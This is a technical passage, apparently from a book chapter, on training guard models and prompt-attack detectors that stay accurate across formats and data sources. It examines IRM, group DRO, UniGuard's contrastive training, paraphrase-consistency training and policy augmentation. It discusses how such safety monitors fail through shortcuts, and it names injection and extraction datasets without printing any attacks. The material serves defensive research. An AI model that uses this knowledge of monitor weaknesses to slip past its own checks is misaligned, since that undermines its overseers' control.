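IRM raised accuracy on the reversed data by 9.9 points for comments about Black people and made no real difference for comments about mental illness and learning disabilities (the "neurodiverse" group). Guessing would score 50%, so even 58.1% is poor. Adragna and colleagues estimated how well a classifier could do if it ignored the group by training one on comments that mention no group, and it scored 80.3%. This estimate is rough because those comments may be easier or harder to classify, but IRM seems to have closed less than a third of the gap.

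IRM also kept using the mention. A detector that ignored it would be equally accurate under both conditions. Let a be the accuracy on comments where the mention points to the correct label, and d the accuracy where it points to the wrong one. The mention is right in 85% of the pooled training data and 10% of the test data, so for the first row:

0.85a + 0.15d = 80.6

0.10a + 0.90d = 58.1

The solution is a = 85 and d = 55 for IRM, and a = 93 and d = 43 for ERM. IRM therefore reduced the effect of the mention (a − d) from about 50 points to 30. The study's own fairness measure, which compares error rates on comments with and without the mention, gives almost the same values (49.6 for ERM and 29.8 for IRM).

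The penalty caused at least part of the improvement. When the researchers added an explicit marker to each vector showing whether the comment mentioned the group, ERM's accuracy on the reversed data fell from 48.2% to 38.8%, while IRM's fell only from 58.1% to 56.0%.

All these results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose both methods' settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, as in the Colored MNIST experiment.

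### A stable feature that does not cause harm

Adragna and colleagues suspected that IRM had come to rely on comment length. To check, they built simpler comment vectors from the vectors for single words. One version adds up the word vectors, so longer comments tend to have larger totals. The other averages them, which keeps the direction of the total but removes the information about length. Both versions included the explicit group marker. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups.

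| Comment vector | ERM, training conditions | IRM, training conditions | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum of word vectors | 84.5 | 80.0 | 56.5 | 62.3 |
| Average of word vectors | 85.1 | 50.0 | 12.0 | 50.0 |

Without comment length, IRM's performance dropped to chance. ERM apparently relied on the group marker alone, which would score 85% in training and 10% on the reversed data. The researchers concluded that length was the best candidate for the stable feature. Length predicted toxicity in both training environments, so IRM would not discard it, but making a comment longer does not make it toxic. They expect a detector that relies on length to do worse on Twitter, which limits length.

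The experiment does not quite prove this. An average of word vectors still contains information about insults, so a good classifier should beat chance with it. But averaging makes the numbers much smaller, and the training discouraged large weights, so the classifier may have failed to use that information.

If the explanation is right, IRM may also struggle when the format changes, because length is part of the format. Two sources of chat messages could easily share a link between length and harm that disappears in tool logs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general problem that a spurious feature can look invariant if the environments do not vary the right nuisance factors. Adragna and colleagues deliberately varied only the link between the mention and toxicity, so IRM had little chance of detecting any other shortcut.

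### Rare groups in the WILDS benchmark

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic distribution shifts, also includes Civil Comments but adds no artificial shortcut. The test comments come from different articles than the training comments, and tags mark which of eight identities each comment mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. The benchmark calculates accuracy separately for the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each identity, and the lowest of these 16 figures is the worst-group accuracy. A detector trained with ERM correctly classified 92.2% of all comments but 56.0% of those in its worst group.

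The benchmark compares ERM with IRM and two other methods. CORAL adds a penalty when the features have different averages or covariances in different environments, which pushes the network towards features that look statistically alike everywhere. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimize over f: max over g of R_g(f)

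Here R_g is the average loss on group g. In effect, training gives more weight to whichever group the detector handles worst.

The table shows results for toxic comments and for two datasets whose test examples come from sources not in the training data. In one, the model predicts the star rating of a product review by a new reviewer, and the score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. In the other, it predicts whether an image from a new hospital shows a tumour.

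| Method | Toxic comments, worst group | Reviews, new reviewers | Tumours, new hospital |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 56.0 | 53.8 | 70.3 |
| CORAL | 65.6 | 52.9 | 59.5 |
| IRM | 66.3 | 52.4 | 64.2 |
| Group DRO | 70.0 | 53.3 | 68.4 |

The gains on toxic comments are weak evidence that invariance helps. The benchmark's versions of CORAL and IRM also sampled the rare groups more often during training, and *WILDS* attributes their gains to this sampling. The detector had also trained on comments about every group in the test, whereas the other nine datasets involve new sources. On those nine, the three methods generally failed to beat ERM.

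The later method in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) favours changes to the network that reduce the loss in several environments at once. Its worst-group score on toxic comments was 4 points higher than the best of these scores. The test used the same familiar groups, so this result also concerns rare groups rather than new formats.

Group DRO could still remove a format shortcut that the shop already knows about. In the two-cue example, the shop could put harmful chats and harmless logs in one group, where format points to the correct label, and harmless chats and harmful logs in another, where it points to the wrong one. A positive weight on format raises the loss in the second group and a negative weight raises it in the first, so the worst-group loss is lowest when format has no weight.

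Using sources A and B as the groups would not work, because the format cue is more predictive than the content cue in both. The better grouping needs enough harmless chats and harmful logs, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a network can overfit when groups are too small.

### How hard ordinary training is to beat

IRM has performed no better on images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, introduced DomainBed, a set of tests that compares methods under equal conditions. No method, including IRM, beat carefully tuned ERM by a significant margin.

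*On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reprints the DomainBed scores for six image datasets. The average was 70.9% for ERM, 70.6% for IRM, 70.1% for group DRO and 71.8% for CORAL. Even on Colored MNIST, the task designed for IRM, IRM scored only 52.0%, compared with 51.5% for ERM. Both figures are averages over three choices of test environment, and a model that ignored colour would score about 73% in each. IRM probably lost its advantage because the settings behind these scores were chosen without using the test environment.

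*ERM++* (2023) improved the tuning of ERM further and outperformed all the recent specialised methods on DomainBed. This suggests that the shop should tune an ordinary detector carefully before adding a penalty to it.

Recent results for pretrained language models are fewer and more mixed. In their marker-word study, Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a shortcut that occurs naturally in text. The task was to tell two professions, such as physician and nurse, apart from short biographies. They selected the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of them in one training environment, 80% in the other and none in the test. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, IRM raised accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%.

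This gain is far larger than the one on toxic comments, perhaps because biographies contain plenty of reliable evidence about a person's work. Actors' names in film reviews were harder to handle. A moderate penalty raised accuracy on the test reviews only slightly, from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times as strong made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but lowered accuracy to 70.4%.

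In harm detection, the closest equivalent to Grunenwald and colleagues' linear classifier is an activation probe. Fine-tuning a guard model changes billions of weights, so there are many more ways to lower the penalty while still relying on the shortcut.

No published study seems to have tested IRM on a current guard model with formats as environments. The nearest experiment concerns how a model answers requests. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to respond safely to the same case in different forms. Some forms were multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, whose answers a program can mark. Others were open-ended requests, often with adversarial wording, whose answers another language model had to judge.

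One of the methods they tested was V-REx, a relative of IRM that penalizes differences in loss between environments:

minimize over f: average of R_e(f) + λ · variance of R_e(f)

A classifier can reduce the penalty by getting worse on the format it handles best. If the loss is 0.1 on multiple-choice questions and 0.5 on open requests, the variance is 0.04. Lowering the loss on open requests to 0.1 would remove the penalty, but so would raising the loss on multiple-choice questions to 0.5.

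Wang and colleagues closed the loophole by using the loss on the checkable questions as a target that the penalty cannot change. The penalty is the squared difference between each open form's loss and this target. The table shows the percentage of safety cases in which the model handled every form correctly. For the last column, the researchers wrote the prompts with different models and procedures.

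| Penalty | Familiar prompts | New prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 71.2 | 13.7 |
| V-REx | 35.4 | 8.8 |
| Fixed target | 84.6 | 60.8 |

V-REx halved consistency on familiar prompts. It did much less damage in mathematics, where a program can grade most answers, so Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to unreliable judging of open-ended answers.

Every training example for a guard model has a label, so unreliable judging is less of a concern. But Alfano and colleagues found, using logs from real deployments, that some formats are harder than others. Forcing equal losses across formats could therefore make a guard worse on simple chat prompts. IRM avoids this problem because it requires the same classifier to be optimal in every format but allows the loss to differ between them.

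A guard experiment would also need data grouped into suitable environments. Ordinary reasoning datasets don't group problems by shared logic, so Cheng et al. (2026) constructed such groups in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*. Most collections of harm data also lack this kind of grouping.

### Seven fixes for prompt-attack detectors

Fomin tried seven standard fixes to close the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) results. He applied six to the probe on Llama 3.1 8B, whose AUC was 8.4 points lower under LODO, and one to a probe on Gemma 3 27B.

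| Fix | What it changes | Effect under LODO (points) |
|---|---|---:|
| Adversarial domain training | learns features that hide the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | deletes 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Reweighting by 1/n | gives every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Reweighting by 1/√n | a milder version of the same | −0.5 |
| Reweighting by category | balances the types of attack | −0.8 |
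| Class balancing | balances malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Removing shortcuts (Gemma) | sets 22 autoencoder features to zero | +0.7 |

Here n is the number of prompts in a dataset. Class balancing has two values because Fomin balanced the labels both within each dataset and overall.

The effects appear to be changes in accuracy, while the 8.4 points are a difference in AUC, so dividing one by the other would be misleading. Still, none of the methods in the table looks like a solution. Fomin describes his search for good settings as reasonable but not exhaustive, which matters most for adversarial training because it has the most settings to tune.

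Adversarial domain training adds a second classifier that is trained to predict which dataset an example came from, using the detector's features. The detector is trained to classify harm and to make the second classifier fail. Accuracy rose by 13 points on BIPIA, a dataset of planted instructions, and fell by 9 on the password-extraction prompts in Mosscap. Fomin found no setting that both improved the average and gave stable results from run to run.

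Subspace projection is simpler. If the columns of V are the 16 directions that best identify the dataset, each activation vector x becomes:

x′ = x − V Vᵀ x

This deletes everything the vector contains along those directions. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks in emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, where the attacks arrive through an agent's tools. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions instead changed the average by only −0.02 points, so the loss comes from the information in the original directions.

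The directions that separate the datasets evidently contain information about harm as well as about the source. The differences between the average activations of 17 datasets span at most 16 directions. If every dataset had only one label, the average activation for malicious prompts would be a weighted average of some dataset averages, and the average for benign prompts would be a weighted average of the others. The difference between the two would lie within those 16 directions, so deleting them all would give malicious and benign prompts the same average activation.

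Fomin's case is less extreme. Six of the datasets contain both labels, and he took the directions from a classifier's weights instead of from averages. But 11 datasets have only one label, so considerable overlap is likely. For example, a probe might recognise InjecAgent by the instructions in its tool results, and those same instructions make its prompts malicious.

Adversarial training has the same problem. Suppose the shop has equal numbers of chats and logs, and 90% of the chats and 10% of the logs are harmful. If training removes all information about the source from the features, the detector must flag the same share q of both. Its error rate is then at least 0.9 − q on chats and q − 0.1 on logs, for an average of at least 40%, even if each case could otherwise be classified perfectly.

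The reweighting methods probably fail for the same reason as in the two-cue example, where the shortcut was useful however the sources were weighted.

IRM was not among the seven fixes. The 40% limit does not apply to it because it does not require the features to hide the source. But when all the examples in a dataset have the same label, a probe that recognises the dataset incurs almost no IRM penalty. IRM would therefore probably not have closed the gap on this collection either, at least with the datasets as environments.

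### Partial invariance as a compromise

All these methods assume that a useful cue means the same thing in every environment. This assumption often fails in harm detection because policies differ. In *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance*, Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2021) give the example of online forums, where a remark about a group's identity may be toxic from outsiders but acceptable among members. They propose grouping similar environments and requiring invariance only within each group.

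Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, illustrate the benefit with a small model. The quantity to predict is y, and c is +1 in some environments and −1 in others:

y = x₁ + c · x₂ + noise

x₃ = y + other noise

The features x₁ and x₂ and the first noise term are independent, and each has variance σ², which varies between environments. IRM rightly excludes x₃, because x₃ is a consequence of y and its usefulness depends on σ². IRM also excludes x₂, because the sign of its effect on y changes between environments. A predictor that uses only x₁ has an average squared error of 2σ². If we group the environments by the value of c and apply IRM within each group, the predictor can also use x₂, and the error falls to σ².

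For the shop, x₂ might be whether a home address leaves the company. Sending an address out breaks the rules in customer support but is routine when the shop books a courier. A detector required to be invariant across both tasks would ignore addresses, while partial invariance would produce one detector for each policy.

The method has two versions. Partitioning trains only on environments similar to the one where the model will be used. Conditioning trains on all environments but applies the invariance penalty only to the similar ones, so it discards no data. Choraria and colleagues tested both on data that change over time, treating recent periods as the most similar to the future. The table shows the squared error for predicting house prices and the accuracy for labelling technical terms in scientific texts. Where they tried two definitions of "recent" on the texts, the table gives the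 better result.

| Training | House prices, error | Scientific terms, accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERM, all periods | 0.475 | 80.0 |
| ERM, recent periods | 0.431 | 80.4 |
| IRM, all periods | 0.522 | 79.5 |
| IRM, partitioned | 0.427 | 80.7 |
| IRM, conditioned | 0.490 | 81.2 |

Partial invariance improved on full IRM in both tasks. On house prices, though, ordinary training (ERM) on the recent data alone had almost the same error as partitioned IRM. Partitioned IRM had a clearer advantage in the worst decade, with an error of 0.873 compared with 0.963 for ERM on the same data. The differences on scientific texts are about as large as the variation between training runs.

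The method also requires information about which environments are similar. Dates provide a natural order, but formats and policies do not, and the number of possible groupings grows exponentially with the number of environments. In use, the system must also assign each input to a group. The shop knows whether an input came from customer support or the courier service, so it can choose the right detector. A new agent framework would not belong to any existing group, so someone would have to decide which one it most resembles.

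## Training on the same case in many formats

A team without suitable environments can write them. If every training case appears both as a chat and as a tool log, with the same label, format no longer predicts the label. In the two-cue example, the format cue's weight would be ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. Pooled datasets rarely contain the same case in two formats.

Training on matched versions of a case does not remove every shortcut. A detector could still learn one rule for chats and an unrelated rule for logs, and both might fail on a third format. Researchers have therefore added terms to the training objective that reward a detector for treating versions of a case alike. The whole approach depends on the versions having the same label, which is not easy to ensure.

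### A thousand cases in five formats

Pham and colleagues trained their UniGuard model on 1,000 cases from four public safety datasets, chosen to include both clear and difficult ones. The user prompts and any assistant answers came directly from those datasets. A version of the language model GLM-4.7-Flash with its refusals removed wrote everything else.

| Format | Examples | Average length (tokens) |
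|---|---:|---:|
| User prompts | 1,000 | 53 |
| Assistant answers | 496 | 130 |
| Conversations | 1,000 | 275 |
| Traces of one agent | 3,992 | 1,000 |
| Traces of several agents | 1,994 | 1,042 |

A separate breakdown in the paper lists 2,000 conversations. Half of the traces are safe and half are unsafe, so recognising that an input is a trace doesn't help predict its label. A typical case has about four single-agent traces, some safe and some unsafe, so a "case" is closer to a topic than to one situation with one correct verdict.

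The starting point was the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. UniGuard takes a weighted average of its token vectors, much as an attention probe does, and passes the result to a linear classifier. Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

L = L_class + 0.3 · L_contrast + L_cal

Suppose a batch contains the request for Dana Reed's address both as a prompt and as a tool log. Both versions are labelled unsafe, but the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.95 for the prompt and 0.30 for the log.

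The classification loss is the usual one, averaged over the N examples in the batch:

L_class = −(1/N) Σ_i log p_i(y_i)

Here p_i(y_i) is the probability of the correct label. The prompt contributes 0.05 and the log contributes 1.20, for an average of 0.63. The formula has no term that connects the two examples.

The contrastive loss does connect them. A small extra network converts each example into a vector z of length 1, so the product z_i·z_j measures how similar two examples are, from −1 to 1. For example i and a match m, the loss is:

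−log [ exp(z_i·z_m / 0.07) / Σ_a exp(z_i·z_a / 0.07) ]

A match is another version of the same case with the same label. The sum covers the match and the other examples in the batch, and L_contrast averages the result over all matches and examples.

Suppose the prompt about Dana has a similarity of 0.4 to its matching log, 0.5 to a harmful prompt about weapons and 0.3 to a harmless log. The exponentials are 303, 1,265 and 73, so the matching log has 18% of the total and the loss is 1.69. If training raises the similarity to the matching log to 0.6, its share rises to 80% and the loss falls to 0.23. A safe version of the same case counts as a mismatch, so the loss also separates logs that share a topic and format but differ in label.

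The calibration loss compares c_i, the model's confidence in its verdict on one version, with r_i, the average probability it gives the correct label on the matching versions:

L_cal = average over i of [ 0.2 · max(0, c_i − r_i − 0.05)² + 0.1 · max(0, r_i − c_i − 0.05)² ]

For the prompt, c is 0.95 and r is 0.30. The excess beyond the margin of 0.05 is 0.60, so the penalty is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. For the log, the model's verdict is "safe" with a confidence of 0.70, and r is 0.95. The shortfall beyond the margin is 0.20, so the penalty is 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. Overconfidence has twice the weight because a router can send an underconfident verdict to a reviewer, but a confident error gets no review.

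The model could reduce the log's share of this loss by becoming more confident in the wrong verdict. But at these weights, the classification loss always outweighs the calibration loss if r_i stays fixed during each update. As the probability of a correct verdict rises, the classification loss falls at a rate of at least 1, while the calibration loss rises at a rate of at most 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. The calibration term can therefore slow the growth of confidence but can't reverse it on any training example.

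### What each part of UniGuard contributes

The table shows F1, with ECE in brackets, on the three benchmarks where existing guards did poorly. All four trained versions used the same data.

| Training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (Qwen3Guard 0.6B) | 9.8 (49.2) | 4.3 (41.4) | 56.7 (39.5) | 23.6 (43.4) |
| Classification only | 46.7 (38.6) | 55.0 (37.8) | 65.5 (22.1) | 55.7 (32.8) |
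| Classification and calibration | 42.6 (10.6) | 37.6 (8.9) | 64.4 (5.7) | 48.2 (8.4) |
| Classification and contrastive | 66.0 (26.4) | 66.8 (38.1) | 74.8 (25.4) | 69.2 (30.0) |
| All three losses | 66.4 (7.9) | 64.8 (10.0) | 74.9 (5.9) | 68.7 (7.9) |

Training on the new data with an ordinary loss raised average F1 by 32 points, more than any later addition. Removing the contrastive loss from the full method lowered average F1 by 20.5 points. Removing the calibration loss barely changed F1 but raised average ECE from 7.9 to 30.0.

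Strangely, removing both extra losses lowered F1 by 13.0 points, less than removing the contrastive loss alone. The calibration loss therefore lowered F1 by 7.5 points when the model had no contrastive loss, mostly on PolicyGuardBench, but barely lowered it when the model had one. Perhaps the versions of a case disagree so much without the contrastive loss that the calibration loss holds back many correct verdicts. The result could also be due to chance, because Pham and colleagues report only one score per setting and no variation between training runs.

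UniGuard classified ordinary prompts and answers almost as well as before. Across eight tests, its F1 fell by 0.35 points on average and by 1.0 at most, and its average ECE barely changed.

The F1 scores on the new benchmarks are less impressive than the gains suggest. UniGuard's 66.4 on ATBench is exactly what a detector would get by flagging every trajectory, and its 64.8 on PolicyGuardBench is only 5 points above what flagging everything would get there. UniGuard probably doesn't flag everything, and its scores carry some information, because F1 on ATBench rose to 75.0 when it set aside the quarter or so of verdicts in which it was least confident. But part of the contrastive loss's benefit may be that it raised the scores of traces in general and pushed more of them over the threshold. The version with classification and calibration losses caught at most 54% of the unsafe trajectories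 in ATBench, so flagging more would have helped it even if it ranked trajectories no better. The paper doesn't report AUC, which would show whether the ranking improved.

There is better evidence that the contrastive loss brings different formats together. For each example from 100 held-out cases, Pham and colleagues found the most similar example in another format. It belonged to the same case 3% of the time before training, 27% after training without the contrastive loss, and 40% after training with all three losses. Topic alone could produce some of these matches, since a prompt about presentations and a log about presentations share vocabulary.

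The benchmarks are also closer to the training data than "unseen" implies. UniGuard's training data contain agent traces, so only ATBench's trace format was new. Both datasets sort failures into 14 similar types, and one printed UniGuard example has the label "choosing_malicious_tool", which Li and colleagues also use in ATBench.

Removing the single-agent traces from training lowered F1 by about 4 points on both ATBench and PolicyGuardBench, while removing prompts, answers or conversations lowered it by less than half a point on any benchmark. The single-agent traces seem to matter most, but they also make up nearly half of the data. The multi-agent traces stayed in, so this experiment doesn't show how well UniGuard would classify traces if it had never trained on any.

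Larger versions, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, scored within about a point of the small one on every benchmark. Adding examples with written policies, taken from PolicyGuardBench's own training set, raised F1 on that benchmark to 70.3 but added at most 0.4 points on the other two.

The exact form of the contrastive loss doesn't seem important. A simpler loss that moves the prediction for each version towards the average prediction for the case reached an average F1 of 68.4, against 68.7 for the original. Another, which requires each example to be closer to its match than to a mismatch by a set margin, reached 69.1. A loss that gathered all safe examples around one centre and all unsafe examples around another did much worse, at 49.6. Unsafe examples vary so much that forcing them together probably destroys useful distinctions.

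### Agreement between paraphrases

If agreement between predictions is nearly enough, a team might hope to do without labels altogether. Pinneri and Louizos tried this on the six guards whose verdicts had so often changed under paraphrase. A guard gives the n paraphrases of an answer safety scores p_1 to p_n, and training moves them all towards a common target t:

loss = (1/n) Σ_i |p_i − t|

This formula doesn't include the correct label, so a guard that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of zero. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a medical image model that failed this way. Trained only on a consistency loss, it learned to answer "Yes" to every question, which reduced its accuracy to chance. Adding a loss for correct answers fixed the problem. In *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026), which also covers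 medical image models, the model with the lowest flip rate (1.5%) had the largest share of answers classed as dangerous (98.5%), because it largely ignored the image.

Paraphrase training can make a guard less accurate if the target score is poorly chosen. Suppose five paraphrases of a harmful answer score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98, where 1 means safe. The guard is right about three of them. Their mean is 0.506, just above the threshold of 0.5, so training towards the mean would teach the guard to pass all five. When Pinneri and Louizos used the mean as the target, flip rates were often the lowest of all, but scores rose generally, and some guards no longer rated any answer as confidently unsafe. Training towards the mean lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of answers with human safety labels, and so did training towards the median.

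Their remedy is to look at the shape of the scores before choosing the target. They convert each score to log-odds and use the quartiles Q1, Q2 and Q3 to measure skew:

skew = (Q3 + Q1 − 2·Q2) / (Q3 − Q1)

In the example, the quartiles are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.95, or −1.39, −0.85 and 2.94 in log-odds, which gives a skew of 0.75. A positive skew means that a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest. The target is then the 25th percentile, here 0.20, and the guard learns to flag all five paraphrases. The target is the 75th percentile when the skew is negative and the 40th when there is little skew.

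The method is cautious in only one direction. If a guard wrongly passes four paraphrases of a harmful answer and catches the fifth, the skew is usually negative, so the method sets a high target, which teaches the guard to pass the fifth as well. Without labels, training can only move the guard toward the verdict it already gives most often.

Accuracy on BeaverTails still improved for five of the six guards. The average gain was about 1.6 percentage points (the published figure of roughly 2.5% is relative to each guard's original accuracy). ShieldGemma 2B shows that a guard can become much more consistent with little gain in accuracy. Its average flip rate fell from 35.0% to 6.5%, but its accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 49.1%.

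Over all six guards, the average flip rate fell from 36.1% to 14.9%, but this average weights the three confidence groups equally. Splitting the answers at 0.5 instead shows that flips became less common among answers first scored unsafe but, for five of the six guards, more common among those first scored safe. ShieldGemma 2B's flip rate on answers first scored safe rose from 0.8% to 3.6%.

Even the improvement on unsafe answers may come partly from a larger denominator. The smaller Llama Guard's flip rate fell from 79.49% to 36.78%, which matches 31 of 39 answers before training and 32 of 87 after. The larger Granite Guardian's rates match 47 of 59 before and 66 of 101 after. If these are the real counts, both guards scored more answers as unsafe after training, but the number of flips did not fall.

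Pinneri and Louizos also tested the guards on styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one flip, before and after training.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 58.3 → 37.0 | 84.2 → 74.6 | 6.5 → 10.0 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 84.9 → 27.3 | 91.3 → 82.3 | 13.3 → 17.0 |
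| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 20.0 → 16.7 | 68.9 → 72.0 | 18.9 → 26.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 27.3 → 16.7 | 88.1 → 78.4 | 49.4 → 30.3 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 42.3 → 18.2 | 84.4 → 56.0 | 9.7 → 4.0 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 54.6 → 25.0 | 90.7 → 56.3 | 11.5 → 10.2 |

Fourteen of the eighteen rates fell, so some of the benefit carries over to new styles. Three of the four that rose are in the last column, which probably contains most of the answers. After training, more than a quarter of the answers that the larger Granite Guardian had confidently called safe had at least one restyled version that it called unsafe. A company using it would see more false alarms when customers wrote in an unusual style.

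Calibration also changed unevenly. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 28% to 19% for the smaller Llama Guard and from 26% to 18% for the larger one. It rose from 5% to 9% and from 9% to 13% for the Granite Guardians, which started out well calibrated.

### Varying the policy around a fixed request

Augmented Policy Training (APT) keeps the user's request fixed and varies the policy that comes with it. Liu and colleagues designed it to stop guards from memorising the categories they were trained on. For each of the 24,096 requests in the Aegis 2.0 training set, they made one copy with the policy altered in one of two ways.

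Category deletion removes between one and five categories at random and renumbers the rest. For example, a request about injecting drugs violates category 5 of the original policy, but this becomes category 3 when the categories for sexual content and weapons are deleted, so a model that has memorised "drugs means 5" gets it wrong. At least one of the categories an unsafe request violates always stays in the policy, so the verdict never changes. In Llama Guard's training, by contrast, deleting the violated category changed the example's label to safe.

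In guideline editing, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet receives a safe request and rewrites the policy so that the request violates it, either by editing an existing category or by adding a new one. For example, a request for a list of perverse words to call someone is safe under the original policy but becomes unsafe once the harassment category forbids lists of insults. If no sensible rule would forbid the request, some categories are removed from the policy at random instead, and the guidelines stay the same.

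The table compares the results with those of larger guards on the requests about financial risks, whose categories were absent from training. The last column shows how well each model named the violated category.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, naming the category |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B, no extra training | 38 | 98 | 54 | 19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 99 | 55 | 71 | 2 |
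| Llama 3.2 1B, APT | 90 | 78 | 83 | 39 |
| Gemma 2 2B, no extra training | 93 | 72 | 81 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary fine-tuning | 97 | 61 | 75 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, APT | 80 | 81 | 80 | 34 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 80 | 55 | 65 | 53 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 78 | 63 | 70 | 62 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 96 | 74 | 83 | 25 |

With APT, the 1-billion-parameter Llama beat two guards about eight times its size and tied with the third. It kept the F1 of 87 on Aegis that it had reached through ordinary fine-tuning, but was still much worse than Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B at naming the violated category. For Gemma, APT only undid the damage of ordinary fine-tuning, leaving it just as good as the untrained model at separating safe requests from unsafe ones. The developers also used 800 other financial requests to guide their choices, so the financial policy was not entirely new to them.

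Liu and colleagues checked that the gain did not come from having twice as many examples. Training on exact duplicates gave an F1 of 67, lower than training without them. Category deletion alone gave an F1 of 77, and guideline editing alone gave 67, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%.

Class balance is a more likely confound, and the duplicates do not control for it. Unsafe examples make up 51% of the original data and 67% of the combined data, which includes 7,752 safe requests that guideline editing turned into unsafe ones. A model trained on the combined data would probably flag more requests even if it ignored the policy, which could explain why APT had higher recall than ordinary fine-tuning.

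The altered policies also introduce a shortcut. An added category appears only in examples where the request violates it, so a thirteenth category always means "unsafe". Among examples with deleted categories, 75% are unsafe. A model could learn to favor "unsafe" whenever the policy differs from the original, which would help explain the many false alarms after guideline editing alone. Including harmless requests as well as violating ones for each added category would remove this shortcut.

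### When a new version changes the label

Apart from guideline editing, these methods assume that rewriting a case doesn't change its label. But the label can change when the new format requires facts that the old one lacked. Suppose a customer support employee asks the shop's assistant for Dana's address to check a delivery. The answer is harmless because the employee is allowed to see the address. A tool log of the same disclosure might end with an email, which needs a recipient. If the model writing the log invents a recipient outside the company, the log describes a leak. A detector that learned to treat the chat and the log alike would be wrong about one of them.

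Whether an action is acceptable can depend on the setting. Wen and colleagues point out that buying alcohol may be fine on a shopping website but forbidden in a company's purchasing system.

UniGuard's data have this problem on a larger scale. The model that wrote the traces had instructions to create a "new safety case" and not to copy the source. Besides the log in which an agent deletes a folder of presentations, the paper prints two more unsafe versions of the harmless answer about presenting well. In one, an agent ignores a privacy check and puts confidential budget figures into a slide deck. In the other, an assistant advises the founder of a recruiting company to hide evidence of bias from investors.

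Each version has its own label, so the contrastive loss doesn't pull the safe answer towards the unsafe traces. It pulls the three unsafe versions together, though they describe different harms: lost files, a privacy breach and a deception. They share only the topic of presentations and an "unsafe" label. UniGuard's training is therefore weak evidence that a detector can learn that one harm takes several forms. The improvement may come more from having safe and unsafe examples of the same topic in the same format, which discourages a detector from relying on topic or format. Pham and colleagues don't mention any human check of the generated versions.

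Pinneri and Louizos filtered their paraphrases, but the filter let through many pairs that people did not consider equivalent. One test pair was "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" and "They should go back to their own country." The first could be a statement about immigration law, while the second is a familiar insult. Before training, the larger Llama Guard gave them safety scores of 0.50 and 0.02, a reasonable difference. After training, it scored them 0.19 and 0.06. This is an improvement by the study's measure, but the guard now flags a sentence that may be harmless.

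APT depends on Claude to get the new labels right. One question in the data asks whether it would be fine for humans to eat any animal. Claude added a rule against advocating the eating of endangered or culturally taboo animals, and the question's label became "unsafe", although the question advocates nothing. Liu and colleagues checked which topics the new categories covered, but they do not report how often the new labels were right.

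Demirkiran and Ernstberger were much stricter when they built LinguaGuardBench. Their rewrites could not add urgency or permission, either of which might change whether an action is acceptable. Reviewers rejected none of the rewrites and repaired one. But this was a far easier job, because they only had to change a short instruction, while turning a prompt into a log means writing nearly all of the log.

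Errors in test labels also make small score differences less reliable. Five people reviewed all of ATBench and corrected only 5 of its 1,000 safe-or-unsafe labels. On PolicyGuardBench, new human labels for 287 examples agreed with the originals 89.8% of the time. Dropping the calibration loss raised UniGuard's F1 on that benchmark by 2 points, which is too small a gain to be reliable given that level of disagreement.

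### Synthetic cases and real logs

UniGuard's training traces are synthetic, like the ATBench trajectories, and never exceed 7,000 tokens. A real agent's log can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, most of them irrelevant, and there are no UniGuard results for logs like that.

Training on synthetic traces can still improve accuracy on real ones. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 4B, a general model, on 2,000 additional trajectories that they generated with the method behind ATBench. Its accuracy on R-Judge, a benchmark of real agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. But the probe that Alfano and colleagues trained on one synthetic campaign did much worse on logs from real deployments. The variety of the synthetic data may explain the difference, since the ATBench method deliberately varies tools, risks and scenarios.

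Neither experiment tested matched versions of the same case. UniGuard's ablations didn't quite test them either, because every version of the model was trained on groups of related examples, with or without the losses that compare them. The missing control is a model trained on the same number of prompts, conversations and traces from unrelated cases, with the same balance of labels in each format. If it did as well on real logs as a model trained on matched cases, developers could skip the matching and collect safe and unsafe examples in every format they can find.

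## Changing how the detector reads its input and when it defers

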